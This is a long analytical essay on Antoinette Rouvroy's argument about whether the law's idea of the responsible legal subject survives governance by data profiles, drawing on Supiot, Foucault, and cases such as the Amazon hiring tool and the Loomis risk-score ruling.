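# Antoinette Rouvroy's "Homo juridicus est-il soluble dans les données?" and the legal subject under data-driven governance

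## The 2018 chapter and the question in its title

Law treats people as able to understand a rule, decide whether to obey it and answer for the result. Banks, insurers, retailers and public authorities also deal with people through statistical models of behaviour, which work whether or not the person understands or decides anything. In the title of a 2018 book chapter, "Homo juridicus est-il soluble dans les données?" ("Is homo juridicus soluble in data?"), the Belgian legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy asks whether law's idea of the person can survive this practice. *Homo juridicus*, legal man, is the French jurist Alain Supiot's name for the human being as law establishes it, someone who has rights and duties and lives by shared meanings as well as by biology.

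### The chapter and its setting

The chapter appears in *Law, Norms and Freedoms in Cyberspace*, a bilingual volume that Elise Degrave, Cécile de Terwangne and others edited in honour of Yves Poullet. Larcier published the book in Brussels as number 43 in the collection of CRIDS, the University of Namur's research centre on information, law and society. Poullet's colleagues, friends and former doctoral students contributed chapters on law, norms and freedoms, three themes of his research.

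Poullet was one of the founders of information technology law in Europe. Degrave, De Terwangne and colleagues (2018) recall in *Yves Poullet, un homme à multiples facettes*, the volume's opening tribute, that he set up a centre for computing and law at Namur, whose first public event, in September 1979, was a conference on data banks, companies and private life. He ran the centre until he became the university's rector in 2010, and he sat on Belgium's privacy commission for 12 years. Just before he became rector, the centre merged with two other Namur groups to form CRIDS, where Rouvroy works. The merger brought philosophers, sociologists and anthropologists together with the lawyers. Poullet had spent much of his career on the legal protection of people whose data others process, so a tribute to him was a fitting place to ask whether the person the law protects would last.

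Rouvroy took her doctorate in law at the European University Institute in Florence in 2006 and has held a research post from the FNRS, Belgium's Fund for Scientific Research, since 2008, according to the University of Namur's page *Antoinette Rouvroy*. In *Le gouvernement algorithmique ou l'art de ne pas changer le monde*, she says she first studied the supposed predictive power of genetic tests, and what it would mean for equal chances in jobs and insurance, and then turned to the statistics that companies and states run on mass data. In both cases, institutions act on a forecast about a person who has not yet done anything.

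This report takes its title and question from the 2018 chapter. The argument it credits to Rouvroy comes from texts she wrote between 2010 and 2018, some with the philosopher Thomas Berns. The main ones are *Le nouveau pouvoir statistique* (Rouvroy and Berns, 2010); *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation* (Rouvroy and Berns, 2013), which states the argument more fully; a January 2016 report for the Council of Europe; and Rouvroy's 2017 talk *Penser le sujet comme puissance*. In the talk, which comes closest to the chapter's title, Rouvroy asked how to guarantee "the survival of legal subjects" and how to make individuals count as persons in their own right when industry can exploit them in bulk as temporary bundles of data.

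### Supiot's homo juridicus

Supiot, a specialist in labour law, published *Homo juridicus* in French in 2005. His argument in the English edition, *Homo Juridicus* (2017), starts outside law, with the idea that human beings live in two universes at once. They live in a physical universe of bodies and their surroundings, and in a universe of symbols, which they enter through language and leave only at death. A piece of carved wood belongs to nature, but it is also a stick, and a possible opponent will quickly grasp what it signifies. Supiot uses the term "institution of reason" for the way a person learns to reconcile a limitless imagination with the limits of the body, which include birth and death. His model for this is language, since a child can speak freely only after accepting rules of speech that the child did not choose.

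Law plays a similar role in Western societies. In *Calling Power to Reason*, a review of the book, Krever writes that law connects "our infinite mental universe with our finite physical existence" and so makes people *homo juridicus*, rational members of a society. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights opens by stating that human beings are born free and endowed with reason. Supiot sees freedom and reason as precarious constructions that institutions have to maintain.

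No experiment could therefore show that the legal person exists. Moullier (2006), in *L'individu saisi par le droit*, quotes the view that to picture man as a unique and indivisible individual, equal to all others and irreducibly different from them, is "an act of faith" beyond the reach of experimental science. For the same reason, no experiment could refute this belief. In the interview *L'imaginaire juridique, représentations collectives, us et coutumes*, Supiot (2022) counts the equality and liberty of the French constitution among such beliefs, along with the "self-evident" truths of the American Declaration of Independence.

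Evidence cannot refute a belief of this kind, but the belief can still lapse if institutions stop sustaining it. According to Supiot, law is not the only institution that can serve this purpose. Many societies in China, Japan, Africa and India long relied on ritual and religion, and law separated from these in ancient Rome, where it made room for rules of purely human origin. *Homo juridicus* therefore emerged at some point in history and could disappear. Moullier objects that talking about founding dogmas may treat cultures as fixed by origins that are more mythical than real. That is a fair criticism of Supiot's history, but it does not affect the narrower claim that legal personhood is not an experimental finding.

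Supiot had already described how the legal subject might disappear, using an image very close to the one in Rouvroy's title. In a passage that Gagnon (2006) quotes in *Sur la fonction anthropologique du droit*, he describes a society in which social ties are reduced to communication, and actions to reactions to signals. The danger, he writes, is that the subject becomes diluted in the network and nobody answers for anything any more.

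Supiot's later work contrasts government by law with what he calls governance by numbers. In the 2022 interview, he says that law lies between ideals and the balance of power, and that it would cease to be law if it gave up the idea of justice to become a tool of scientific management. Governance by numbers has no such place for justice. Supiot explains it through the history of work. Taylorism, the early twentieth-century method of splitting labour into timed movements, treated the worker as a cog in a clock. Governance by numbers treats the worker as software that must reach numerical targets, however little these have to do with the experience and meaning of the task. He thinks such a system can only run into a catastrophic limit, and gives the hospitals in the Covid-19 pandemic as his example.

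A numerical target still has an addressee, since the hospital manager has to know the figure to try to meet it. Rouvroy and Berns describe a way of governing that can work without such an addressee.

### Algorithmic governmentality

"Governmentality" is the French philosopher Michel Foucault's term for the many ways of steering people's conduct, of which legislation is only one. Rouvroy and Berns define algorithmic governmentality as a type of rationality based on the automated collection, aggregation and analysis of mass data to model, anticipate and affect possible behaviour in advance. They call it "a-normative" because data mining relates each case to a shifting set of correlations and needs no general norm of the kind older statistics used. Those statistics measured people against an average, and for the nineteenth-century statistician Adolphe Quetelet the average man was an ideal as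 well as a description. Rouvroy and Berns recognise that people still direct algorithmic systems, since designers build their own intentions into them and clients order them for their own ends.

They divide the process into three stages, which in practice run together.

It begins with collection. States gather data for security and to manage resources, companies for marketing, and scientists for research, while individuals post a lot about themselves. Much of this material is stored by default, before anybody knows how it will be used. Rouvroy and Berns say that people leave such data behind as traces more than they hand them over. Each item (a purchase, a journey, the choice of a word) loses its context and becomes a bare signal. People therefore tolerate the collection, since a single trace means nothing and seems harmless. The data also have a reputation for objectivity, because nobody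 intended them as statements and so it seems they cannot be lies. Consent means little here, because there is no definite purpose to agree to when the data are collected.

Next, software searches the stored data for correlations. Traditional statistics tested a hypothesis that a researcher had already formed, whereas machine learning derives hypotheses from the data. The resulting knowledge looks free of anyone's point of view. Rouvroy and Berns accept the use of correlations, provided that people keep doubting them, distinguish correlation from cause, and watch for predictions that bring about what they predict. They add that politics properly refuses to act on correlations alone. Rouvroy pointed out in 2017 that the apparent neutrality is partly false, because someone has to clean the data and decide how strong a correlation must be before it counts. Without those choices, the machine finds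 patterns in noise, much as people see creatures in clouds.

The last stage is action on behaviour. An institution matches a person to a profile, a statistical model of behaviour built from many people's data, and treats the person accordingly when granting credit, pricing insurance, deciding on surgery or suggesting a purchase. People can usually see the information that concerns them individually, but they can seldom see the profile that others use to infer what they will want or do. The institution can also act without giving an order, by rearranging a person's surroundings so that disobedience becomes less and less likely.

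Rouvroy and Berns illustrate this with an airline ticket from Brussels to Pisa. A traveller who must leave in three days sees a price of 180 euros, spends half an hour looking elsewhere, finds nothing better and returns to find the price at 230. The site has profiled the customer as a "captive traveller", and the rise acts as an alarm that prompts an immediate purchase. From another computer with a different IP address, the ticket costs 180 euros. The figures are illustrative (in the 2017 talk the fare goes from 100 euros to 105), so the example shows how such pricing would work but not how common it is. The traveller still makes a choice, but the seller is counting on a reflex and gains if the traveller doesn't stop to think.

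The three stages feed one another. What the traveller does next becomes new data, and a failed prediction improves the model instead of discrediting it. In screening for fraud or terrorism, a false alarm does not count as a failure, because the aim is to miss no real case, however many innocent people the system flags. The process never requires anyone to ask the individual for an explanation.

### Two meanings of "soluble"

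Rouvroy's title could mean that data might show the legal subject to be false. If a model can forecast what people will do from the traces they leave, then perhaps the free and reasoning person presupposed by law was always an illusion. The title could also mean that data might make the legal subject unnecessary. People would be as capable of reason as before, but those who govern them would no longer rely on it.

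Rouvroy's texts support the idea that the legal subject becomes unnecessary. In their 2013 article, Rouvroy and Berns write that power no longer addresses people primarily through their capacities for understanding, will and expression, whatever those capacities are, but through their profiles, for example as potential fraudsters or promising pupils. They are explicit that digital methods of power do not imply that individuals are reducible to networks of data or wholly under the control of their devices.

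The 2017 talk gives a further reason why proof that the legal subject misdescribes people would not undermine it. Rouvroy concedes that understanding and will are, in large part, functional fictions, meaning assumptions that law treats as true because its institutions need them, whether or not they describe people accurately. She locates subjectivity mainly in people's capacity to hold back from what they could do and to state for themselves what made them act. She also does not accept that automatic behaviour excludes freedom, since a musician has to acquire many automatisms before being able to play anything with intention. A model that detects people's habits therefore does not show that they are unfree.

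Reality does place some limits on legal fictions. Supiot requires them to be sustainable, meaning compatible with the continuation of human life. Treating labour as a commodity is one such fiction, and he thinks it can last only because social law protects workers. But the test is whether people can live with a fiction, and a better forecast of their behaviour would not settle that.

A statute that forbids something presupposes a reader who can weigh the advantages of obeying against those of disobeying. Rouvroy argues that algorithmic government no longer needs this fiction, and tries to affect people before they think consciously. Her example is the European projects that look for early signs of radicalisation, which target what someone might become rather than what they have done. Rouvroy and Berns quote a passage that shows the same attitude, by Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*.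 Anderson asked who knows why people do what they do, and replied that they do it and we can measure it. He proposed to do without theories of human behaviour altogether, though he had not disproved any of them.

Rouvroy's language grew darker between the two texts. In 2013 she and Berns wrote that fearing a pure loss of subjectivity was as mistaken as believing that personalised services put the individual at the centre of everything. By 2017 she was speaking of the disappearance of the person. The two positions are still fairly close, because she explains that when systems anticipate people, nobody addresses them, and they have neither the occasion nor the need to reply. Since she holds that people become subjects by giving an account of themselves after the event, a government that merely bypasses this capacity could eventually erode it. Supiot's account of the person as an instituted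 belief suggests the same.

This makes the idea of an unnecessary legal subject more serious than it first sounds, but it is still a claim of degree, since Rouvroy and Berns wrote "no longer primarily". A bank may use a profile to choose whom it offers a loan, and on what terms, without consulting anyone's understanding or will, but it still needs a borrower who can sign for the debt.

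## What makes someone a legal person

A borrower's signature creates a debt because the law presumes that the borrower understood the contract and meant to enter it. Nobody checks whether this is true. Unless there was fraud, duress or incapacity, a borrower who skimmed the terms owes the same repayments as one who read every clause.

Rouvroy never sets out her account of the person in order, but it begins with the understanding and will that law presumes people have. These are largely fictions, though law needs them. People are subjects because they can hold back (reticence) and give an account of what they did (enunciation). A profile records only what people have done, so it misses both capacities, and institutions that govern by profile give people fewer occasions to become subjects.

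### A fiction that law needs

At a seminar at the Centre Pompidou in Paris in October 2014, Rouvroy said, "We have never been autonomous." She called the autonomous and rational subject "a functional fiction, especially for law", and said she did not want to make it more or less real. *The Digital Regime of Truth* (Rouvroy and Stiegler, 2016) presents the talk in English with a reply by Bernard Stiegler, the French philosopher who ran the seminar.

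Rouvroy illustrates how law makes its own truths with a confession in court, which counts as true because the law gives it that value, whatever actually happened. But criminal courts in France and Belgium can disbelieve a confession, so a final judgment is a better example. Once the time for appeals has run out, both sides must treat the court's decision as correct, even if the judge got the facts wrong.

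Forecasts of behaviour cannot refute a fiction of this kind, but it can fall out of use. For centuries English courts let people claim land through a tenant called John Doe, whom the courts knew to be imaginary. Parliament abolished the device in 1852 because lawyers no longer needed it. Whether the legal subject is also falling out of use depends on how banks, shops, courts and public offices treat people.

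The legal person is distinct from the human organism. In *Foucault's Perhaps*, the legal philosopher Johan van der Walt explains that for Supiot a human being has two births, one biological and the other into language and then law. On this view, the mother is the first legislator anyone meets, because the infant has to learn her language.

The legal person also differs from the rational individual of economics, although both can choose. Rouvroy regards *homo economicus* as another fiction, which liberal economies use to urge people to produce, perform, consume and enjoy. She rejects this fiction but defends the legal subject. In *Du sujet de droit au sujet libidinal*, the philosopher Mark Hunyadi (2019) gives a reason for treating them differently. A legal rule comes from outside a person's desires and can be obeyed or disobeyed, whereas a nudge promises a benefit to someone who is looking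 for one. (Hunyadi counts taxes and bonuses as nudges, which Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term, did not.) A driver may pay the same sum for a parking fine as for a parking fee, but only a driver who is fined has broken a rule. Rouvroy blurs this distinction when she describes the reader of a statute as someone who weighs the advantages of obeying, because *homo economicus* would do the same.

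### Holding back and giving an account

If understanding and will are mostly fictions, something else must make a person a subject. Rouvroy's *La vie n'est pas donnée* (2017) defines reticence as the capacity not to do everything one is capable of doing. She thinks this capacity is the source of people's basic unpredictability.

Rouvroy's example is a lender who scores applicants by the share of bad payers among people who live in the same type of neighbourhood, use the same type of shops and visit the same online forums. The lender thus treats default like an infection that people catch from their surroundings. But an applicant who lives among people who miss payments might never miss one. Reticence means this kind of restraint, and the lender refuses the loan, or charges more for it, before the applicant has a chance to show such restraint.

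Reticence also has a more everyday meaning for Rouvroy: an unwillingness to be displayed as someone fixed and complete. She told her audience in 2017 that she was not the same person in front of them as she was with her children. People adjust how they present themselves to whoever is present, and she sees nothing dishonest in this, since politeness and decency depend on it. The Latin *persona* was an actor's mask, and data systems bypass that mask by combining signals from settings that a person keeps apart.

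Enunciation concerns what people say about their conduct afterwards. Rouvroy concedes that behaviour is broadly predictable, because much of it is habit and conformity, but she thinks that the way people account for it is not. She borrows the novelist Robert Musil's idea that freedom in a fairly deterministic world is the power to do voluntarily what one wants involuntarily. People exercise this power after the event, when they recognise themselves as the author of an act, fit it into the story of their life and accept its consequences, even if they had little control over what led to it. She calls this rationalisation, and on her view the reasons people give count because people take them on as their own, even though they are often not the causes of what they did.

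The French philosopher Louis Althusser killed his wife in 1980 but never stood trial, because an examining magistrate ruled that he had not been responsible for his actions. Rouvroy reads his autobiography as a lament for the trial he never had, which might have let him recognize himself again in what he had done. The ruling spared him a possible prison sentence, but it also meant that the law never required him to answer for the killing.

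Rouvroy's argument applies to people who are legally expected to answer for themselves, a smaller group than those the law protects. It cannot be an account of legal personality in the technical sense. A newborn baby can inherit a house though it cannot explain itself, and a company can sue its suppliers though it has no inner life to keep private. Someone in a coma also keeps their rights.

### Personalisation without a person

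Rouvroy's case against profiles starts with the limits of data, which record only what took place at some moment. Rouvroy points out that old dreams, past utopias and unrealized projects have no digital existence, although people are guided by them all the time. "A profile is nobody," Rouvroy writes, but it lets institutions avoid dealing with the actual person.

Rouvroy contrasts profiling with a scene Althusser used to explain how ideology works. A policeman shouts "Hey, you there!" in the street and someone turns round. By turning, that person accepts that the call was meant for them, and becomes a subject. Profiling involves no such call. Institutions prefer that people not know their profiles, because people who know may play up to them or try to escape them, and so spoil the results.

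Rouvroy says that the systems companies advertise as personal offer "personalisation without a person", and she explains the phrase with two examples from shopping.

An online bookshop tells a customer who has bought one book that they will like another. Other people who bought the first book get the same suggestion, so the customer seems to belong to a group of readers they will never meet. Members of a reading group can argue about a book, and one of them can say why everyone else is wrong. The bookshop's customers are linked only statistically, and as profiles multiply, each customer is increasingly compared with their own past behaviour. Rouvroy describes the result as a multitude without others.

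Rouvroy's other example is the air fare to Pisa. In the 2017 version, one airline charges 100 euros and a second charges 110, and when she returns to the first, its price has risen to 105. She expects it to go up again if she keeps hesitating, so she books. The offer is closely tailored to her, but nobody has asked what she wants or explained the increase. Rouvroy says that such a system works on people's impulses, and that a person is someone who can rise above them.

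The example is a little weaker than it looks because, at 105 euros, the first airline is still cheaper than its rival, so a traveller who stopped to think would probably buy the ticket too. That makes it harder to show that she has lost the use of her judgement, even though she pays five euros more.

A better case is one Rouvroy imagined in 2014, in which life insurers search online forums for signs that an applicant is a victim of domestic violence and set her premium accordingly. The premium would fit her risk very well, but she would be paying for something that another person might do to her, and that might never happen. The insurer would ignore her capacity to hold back and also treat her as though the harm had already occurred. Rouvroy adds that insurance exists to share such misfortunes among many people, and that an insurer who charged everyone their own "real cost" would abandon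 that purpose.

### Whether people have fewer occasions to answer

The premise that data record only what people have done needs some qualification. Websites log visitors who leave without buying, and banks log missed payments. In the Pisa example, the airline profits from hesitation, and Rouvroy calls the traveller who keeps hesitating "reticent". She allows for this elsewhere, when she writes that algorithmic government remains indifferent to refusals because it adapts the profiles in real time. A refusal therefore leaves a trace, but it goes into the model as more behaviour, and nobody has to treat it as an objection.

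Stiegler raised a related difficulty in 2014, in reply to Rouvroy's claim that some things, such as pity, escape digitisation. He said that everything can be put into digital form, and that the real question is whether it reduces to a calculation. His point also applies to enunciation, because people now write many of their explanations on computers. But Rouvroy may not need the claim that such explanations are unpredictable. Even if a model could forecast word for word what a defendant will say, the forecast would not be a plea, because a plea takes effect only when the defendant enters it. Her remarks on confession in *The Digital Regime of Truth* also suggest that in law, words can matter because of who utters them and where.

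It is also unclear how often people had the chance to explain themselves before data-driven governance. Shops with fixed prices never asked customers to account for their wishes, and neither did booksellers who displayed books in the window. Rouvroy's two shopping examples therefore show a new way of influencing people more than the loss of an earlier chance to explain themselves. Lending is different, since applicants could once explain a bad year to a bank manager in person. Rouvroy also gives an older example from Foucault's history of medicine. Eighteenth-century doctors began a consultation by asking patients what was the matter with them, but their successors asked where it hurt, and the patient's story lost much of its value for diagnosis. This suggests that experts were learning to do without people's own accounts long before computers, and that people can lose the right to be heard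 in one setting while remaining full legal subjects everywhere else.

Rouvroy gives examples but does not count such occasions, and the strength of her claim varies. In 2014 she said there was "no longer any subject in fact". By 2017 she was writing that people had fewer and fewer opportunities to account for themselves. The evidence supports the later claim, mainly for decisions that used to involve an interview or a hearing.

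Hunyadi explains the decline of the legal subject differently, arguing that people give it up because digital tools are so convenient. Users of recommendation sites want to protect themselves against a disappointing hotel or restaurant, and they are glad to avoid the effort of forming an opinion. Calculation gradually replaces judgement, though users still have to choose a site and decide which reviews to believe. He also thinks individual rights contributed to this by favouring the spread of markets and new technology. Rouvroy describes institutions that bypass people's judgement, but her view is closer to Hunyadi's than this suggests, since she ends her 2017 talk by blaming a certain laziness of thought and a lack of courage rather than robots or algorithms. Convenience explains the examples of the bookshop and the hotel site quite well, but not that of the loan applicant, who never asked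 for a score based on the neighbours.

The air ticket example also shows that the legal fiction is still in use. When the traveller clicks to pay, she enters a contract, and if she changes her mind, the airline will hold her to terms she is supposed to have understood and accepted. The seller relies on her reflexes to make the sale, then keeps the money because the law treats the purchase as an act of her will. If this combination is common, the legal subject survives, but only in part. People still carry the obligations of someone who decides for themselves, while those who deal with them make less effort to let them decide.

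### If power makes the subject

Rouvroy and Berns took the idea of governmentality from Foucault, but his account of the person creates a difficulty for anyone who wants to defend the legal subject. Van der Walt contrasts him with Supiot, for whom legal personality is a precondition of liberty and law protects human beings from reduction to quantities. Foucault thought that law helped to measure people. He wrote that the legal reforms of the eighteenth century may have made punishment more humane, but certainly changed its aim. They brought constant surveillance and comparison with a standard of the healthy human being, and in his view these practices created the modern person rather than constraining one who already existed. If he was right, both the legal subject that Rouvroy defends and what she defends it against are products of power.

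Foucault's history also complicates her contrast between laws, which punish acts, and profiles, which target what people might do. In a passage that van der Walt translates, Foucault writes that courts punish acts of aggression and, through them, aggressive inclinations. Judges would reply that they consider a defendant's passions only to explain the facts and judge how far the will was involved, but Foucault thought this answer inadequate. On his account, criminal courts were already looking behind the mask in the nineteenth century.

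Rouvroy concedes a good deal of this. She said in 2014 that the subject does not exist before the norm, and denied that she was returning to a "personological vision". "There is no one," she said, and people speak because of that lack. She defends the legal subject by comparing two ways of making subjects. A law that forbids something leaves people able to do it. Someone who disobeys may end up in court, where the judge has to interpret the rule and the defendant can dispute it. If an authority instead rearranges people's surroundings so that the forbidden act is impossible, no one can disobey, and no court case arises in which someone might challenge the rule.

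Rouvroy finds support in Foucault's Louvain lectures on avowal, the act of confessing, through which individuals become what they have done. The lectures can also support the opposite view, because institutions required the avowals Foucault studied. A defendant who has to explain himself may feel cornered, and nothing like a subject coming into being. Rouvroy admits that people have perhaps never felt as free as they do under algorithmic government, which compels nobody to speak. She evidently thinks that being able to answer back justifies having to answer. Many people would agree, but she asserts this more than she argues for it.

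Rouvroy also says that being a lawyer gives her an "alibi" for not being faithful to Foucault. He and his contemporaries were attacking rigid, hierarchical institutions, which have since given way to looser forms of governance in which nobody seems to decide anything. She proposes to reverse his account of institutions that made bodies docile to norms, arguing that algorithmic systems make norms docile to bodies. This explains why she departs from him, but it does not show that the legal subject was worth having.

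Van der Walt does not discuss Rouvroy but makes an argument that would help her. If power made people completely, nobody would be left to suffer from it. A worker whom society had made only a worker could not experience the job as a loss of liberty. Yet Foucault writes about the convict and the mad poet as if they did suffer, so his theory requires a part of the person that power did not make. Van der Walt concludes that we should keep both Supiot's legal person and Foucault's, because law both protects and frustrates people's autonomy.

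Reticence would serve quite well as that remainder. It is what a person holds back both from legal roles, such as citizen or defendant, and from data profiles, such as bad payer. It lets Rouvroy object to profiling without assuming a free and rational self underneath. She only needs to say that the person might not have done what the data suggested.

One of van der Walt's criticisms of Supiot also applies to Rouvroy. For thousands of years the major legal systems recognised only some human beings as persons, and van der Walt thinks that in practice they still do. Rouvroy compares profiling with a law that lets people refuse, explain and dispute, but she says little about people who never got a hearing from a judge or a bank manager.

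## Who answers for a decision made from data

Courts hold hearings partly to assign a past act and its consequences to the person who must answer for them. Lawyers call this attribution, or imputation. Rouvroy thinks that decisions made from data can defeat attribution, either because the person judged may not have done anything yet or because the person who judges may say that a machine made the decision.

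### How law assigns an act to someone

Suppose a delivery van hits a cyclist. The cyclist's lawyer has to identify an act, such as driving through a red light, and a person who must answer for it. That person can reply that the light was green or that the brakes failed without warning. The judge then decides and gives reasons, which the losing side can challenge on appeal.

Finding out who must answer for an accident is different from finding out what caused it. The driver's employer will usually have to pay, even though it was nowhere near the junction, because the law makes employers answer for what their staff do at work. The cyclist's choice of route also helped cause the accident, but no court would make her pay for that.

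Attribution also differs from prediction. In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, the legal scholar Geddes (2022) imagines a concert at which 99 per cent of the audience got in without a ticket. A prosecutor who charged someone at random would almost certainly be right. But if that person had bought a ticket, they would be punished for what other people did, and their own honesty would have made no difference. In another example, a ride-sharing car injures a pedestrian. In one version, a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time says the car was an Uber. In the other, there is no witness, but 80 per cent of the ride-sharing cars in the area are Ubers. The odds are the same, yet people regard the witness as a more legitimate basis for liability. If market share were enough, Uber would pay for its rivals' accidents, and the rivals would have less reason to drive safely.

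Geddes explains that pre-modern criminal trials relied on the reputation of the accused, as reported by the local community, and did not examine their state of mind. Courts gradually took more interest in what defendants intended, partly because of Enlightenment ideas about free choice and, later, psychology.

In *Pour une défense de l'éprouvante inopérationnalité du droit* (2011), Rouvroy proposes to make intention less central again. She would define legal subjects by their capacity to account for an act afterwards, whether or not they intended it at the time. That would be awkward for a criminal court, because some crimes depend on what a person had in mind when they acted. False testimony under oath, for example, is perjury if the witness lied but not if they misremembered. Rouvroy's proposal explains why a court should listen to the accused, but not how it should decide whether to believe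 them.

### Suspicion without an act

Attribution begins with an act, but the European projects that look for early signs of "potential" radicalisation flag people before they have committed one. Someone accused of planting a bomb can deny it, or admit it and explain, while someone flagged by software as likely to become violent has no act to deny or explain. They can only promise not to become violent, and the software has already made its forecast without their input.

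Rouvroy separates this kind of pre-emption from prevention. Prevention means finding the probable causes of a feared event and acting on them, as a town might if it thought unemployment was driving young men towards violence. Pre-emption involves neither a search for causes nor any attempt to assign intention or responsibility to someone. Its results are also very hard to check. If the police stop a suspect and no attack follows, they may have foiled an attacker or harassed a harmless person, and the outcome looks the same. In *The end(s) of critique*, Rouvroy (2013) says it will be impossible to work out how many of the people flagged are innocent.

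The law acted on forecasts long before machine learning, though. Geddes mentions a parole prediction tool from 1927, whose 21 factors included the race or nationality of the prisoner's father. She also points out that criminal law has never reconciled punishing people for past crimes with locking them up to prevent future ones. Many countries also punish preparation for terrorism. But a prisoner who applies for parole has already been convicted of a crime, and someone charged with preparing an attack has usually bought or downloaded something and can try to explain why. A suspect has much less to dispute when the forecast is drawn from other people's behaviour. Detaining the suspect then takes away the chance to prove the forecast wrong.

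Rouvroy names no particular project and doesn't say what happens to the people it detects, although the consequences for them matter a good deal. A youth worker can visit a teenager without establishing that the teenager has done anything. If an official bans the same teenager from flying, the ban is itself an act that the family can challenge in court. The official, rather than the teenager, then has to answer for an act and justify it. That protects the teenager only if the official can't pass the responsibility on to the software.

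### The employer's excuse

In her 2017 talk, Rouvroy describes how a well-meaning employer might pass on responsibility for a decision. Many bosses know that they are biased, she says, and use a recommendation algorithm in the hope of being more objective.

The tool is trained on the careers of people who work for companies in the same sector, in one country or region. Its makers remove the names, because data protection law requires it. In the records, men hold most of the senior, well-paid jobs. The reasons aren't recorded, and the software doesn't need them, since it only identifies what tends to go with success. When a woman applies for a job or a promotion, it recommends against her. Nobody gives her sex as the reason. The employer can say, perhaps sincerely, "it's not me who is misogynist, the algorithm calculated it", and add that an algorithm has no intentions or feelings.

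Rouvroy doesn't explain how software that never sees a name can disadvantage women. It probably does so through other details associated with sex, such as a career break or a period of part-time work. Something close to her example had already happened at Amazon. In October 2018 Reuters reported that the company had built an experimental tool for rating job applicants and trained it on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. The tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club. Amazon abandoned the project and said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The case supports Rouvroy's account of how the bias gets in, but it also shows that engineers who look for the bias can find it.

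Software can also exclude people less visibly. Geddes imagines three applicants, A, B and C, for a single job. The employer has to reject two of them in any case. But if the tool has learned only from employees who resemble A and B, it will never recommend C, and the employer will in effect be choosing between two people while believing there were three. A manager under pressure may not notice. Geddes cites evidence that people tend to accept numerical assessments and give them more weight than non-numerical information.

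Rouvroy concludes that such tools make prevailing social norms impossible to contest and put decisions beyond the reach of the courts, because nobody can give the reasons for those decisions. Before, the rejected woman could have asked the manager why he preferred a man, and a bad answer would have helped her case, but now he can truthfully reply that he doesn't know.

His ignorance is a poor excuse, and Rouvroy doesn't accept it. She insists elsewhere in the talk that people clean the data and choose the thresholds. Somebody also decided that a well-paid job would count as success, and somebody in the company decided to buy the tool. People could answer for these acts, but she worries that everyone involved will find it convenient not to.

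### The case for slow law

As a remedy, Rouvroy defends the features of law that people usually complain about. The French title of her 2011 article puns on *éprouvant*, because law is tiresome and also puts people, and its own rules, to the test. She contrasts law with "data behaviourism", which she defines in *The end(s) of critique* as a way of producing knowledge about people's future preferences and behaviour from data, without considering their motives or what they say about themselves.

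Because people can break a law, some end up in court, and their cases may show that the rule works badly. The judge may then interpret it differently, or parliament may change it. On Rouvroy's account, the law needs these failures because they give people a chance to challenge it.

The law also bars prosecution of most offences after a certain number of years and restricts courts to the facts that bear on the charge. Rouvroy values these limits because they stop people's whole past from counting against them for ever. A database that stores everything by default has no such limits unless somebody imposes them.

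Rouvroy objects to profiles because nobody negotiates them and the people they describe never have to appear before an authority. She doesn't object to numbers as such. When a health service ranks hospitals by waiting times, the staff know what it is measuring and can argue that the measure is unfair to hospitals with sicker patients. Rouvroy thinks such benchmarking is compatible with due process, the principle that an authority must follow a fair procedure before it decides against someone. She is therefore more tolerant of numerical targets than Supiot is.

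Publishing the workings of an algorithm would not be enough for Rouvroy, who says that even if everything were transparent to everybody, there would still be no space or time to contest the result. A rejected applicant who could read every line of the code would still need someone with a duty to reply. Contestability means that people can dispute a decision, and the grounds for it, before someone who must answer.

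Rouvroy includes the backlog of court cases among the features that interrupt the smooth running of things. This makes slowness harder to defend, because waiting for a courtroom is different from a pause in which the defendant can speak. If a woman waits four years for a ruling on a job she should have had, the delay mainly benefits the employer.

The same article also dismisses individual rights. Rouvroy says that asserting them against algorithmic government is almost as effective as reciting Ronsard, the Renaissance poet, to a tax inspector on duty. Yet she can't really protect trials, as she wants to, while giving up on the rights people need to bring a case. In a discrimination case, for example, the claimant needs a right that the employer has infringed.

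### Whether critics can still get a grip

In *The Ghost in the Legal Machine* (2018), Harkens replies to the 2013 text and disagrees with it about neoliberalism and the possibility of criticism. He agrees that people come to treat the output of algorithms as objective truth.

Rouvroy had written that neoliberal government produces the subjects it needs, people who constantly work on and evaluate themselves, whereas algorithmic government produces no subjects. Harkens objects that algorithms are ideal tools for neoliberal government, which steers people indirectly through economic calculation. Such government needs only people who take part in the market and have a little knowledge of themselves, accurate or not. A driver who lets an insurer put a tracking box in the car, and brakes more gently to get a discount, fits this description well. By 2017 Rouvroy had moved towards the same view,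 saying that algorithmic processes extend and intensify a mode of government that one could call neoliberal. Harkens's objection therefore applies more to her earlier text than to her later position.

Rouvroy and Harkens disagree more deeply about criticism. Rouvroy wrote in 2013 that the validity of algorithmic predictions was not crucial to her argument. In the abstract of her talk *Contestability in the Big Data era*, she goes further and says that predictive profiles are neither accurate nor erroneous, because nobody means them to be true or false. Harkens believes that critics should expose inaccuracies, because people find it hard to keep trusting a system blindly once they have seen its mistakes.

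His best evidence comes from Broward County in Florida, where the courts used risk scores from a private company, Northpointe. The scores were based on 137 questions, none of them about race, and the company would not disclose how it calculated them. Journalists at ProPublica compared the scores with what defendants did over the following two years. Harkens reports their finding that the system wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis, which led to a long public argument about what makes a score fair. Outsiders had tested a secret system and forced its maker to reply. But their method works only when people remain free, so that their behaviour can be compared with the prediction. It would be much less useful for defendants who spent the two years in prison, or for a radicalisation project that stopped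 every suspect.

Harkens also relies on the creativity of lawyers. He thinks people negotiate legal knowledge during a case, so an advocate might let the other side introduce algorithmic evidence in order to discredit it at trial. He sees a risk that lawyers will accept it instead, because they are short of time and money and an argument backed by data is persuasive whether or not it is right. Once judges have accepted such evidence, precedent could entrench its use.

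A Wisconsin case supports both his hope and his fear. Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge had consulted a Northpointe score, complained that he couldn't test the company's secret formula. In 2016 the state's supreme court upheld his sentence, but said that judges must not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that reports containing it must carry written warnings about its limits. Although Loomis never got the formula, he did get a hearing and the court gave its reasons, which is more than Rouvroy's account would suggest.

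### Liability without reasons

A plainer objection to Rouvroy is that the excuse "the algorithm calculated it" has no legal force. Desmoulin Canselier, in *Les intelligences non humaines et le droit*, finds that humans are still the law's only true actors where responsibility is concerned. A company that rejects women because of a piece of software is itself responsible for rejecting them.

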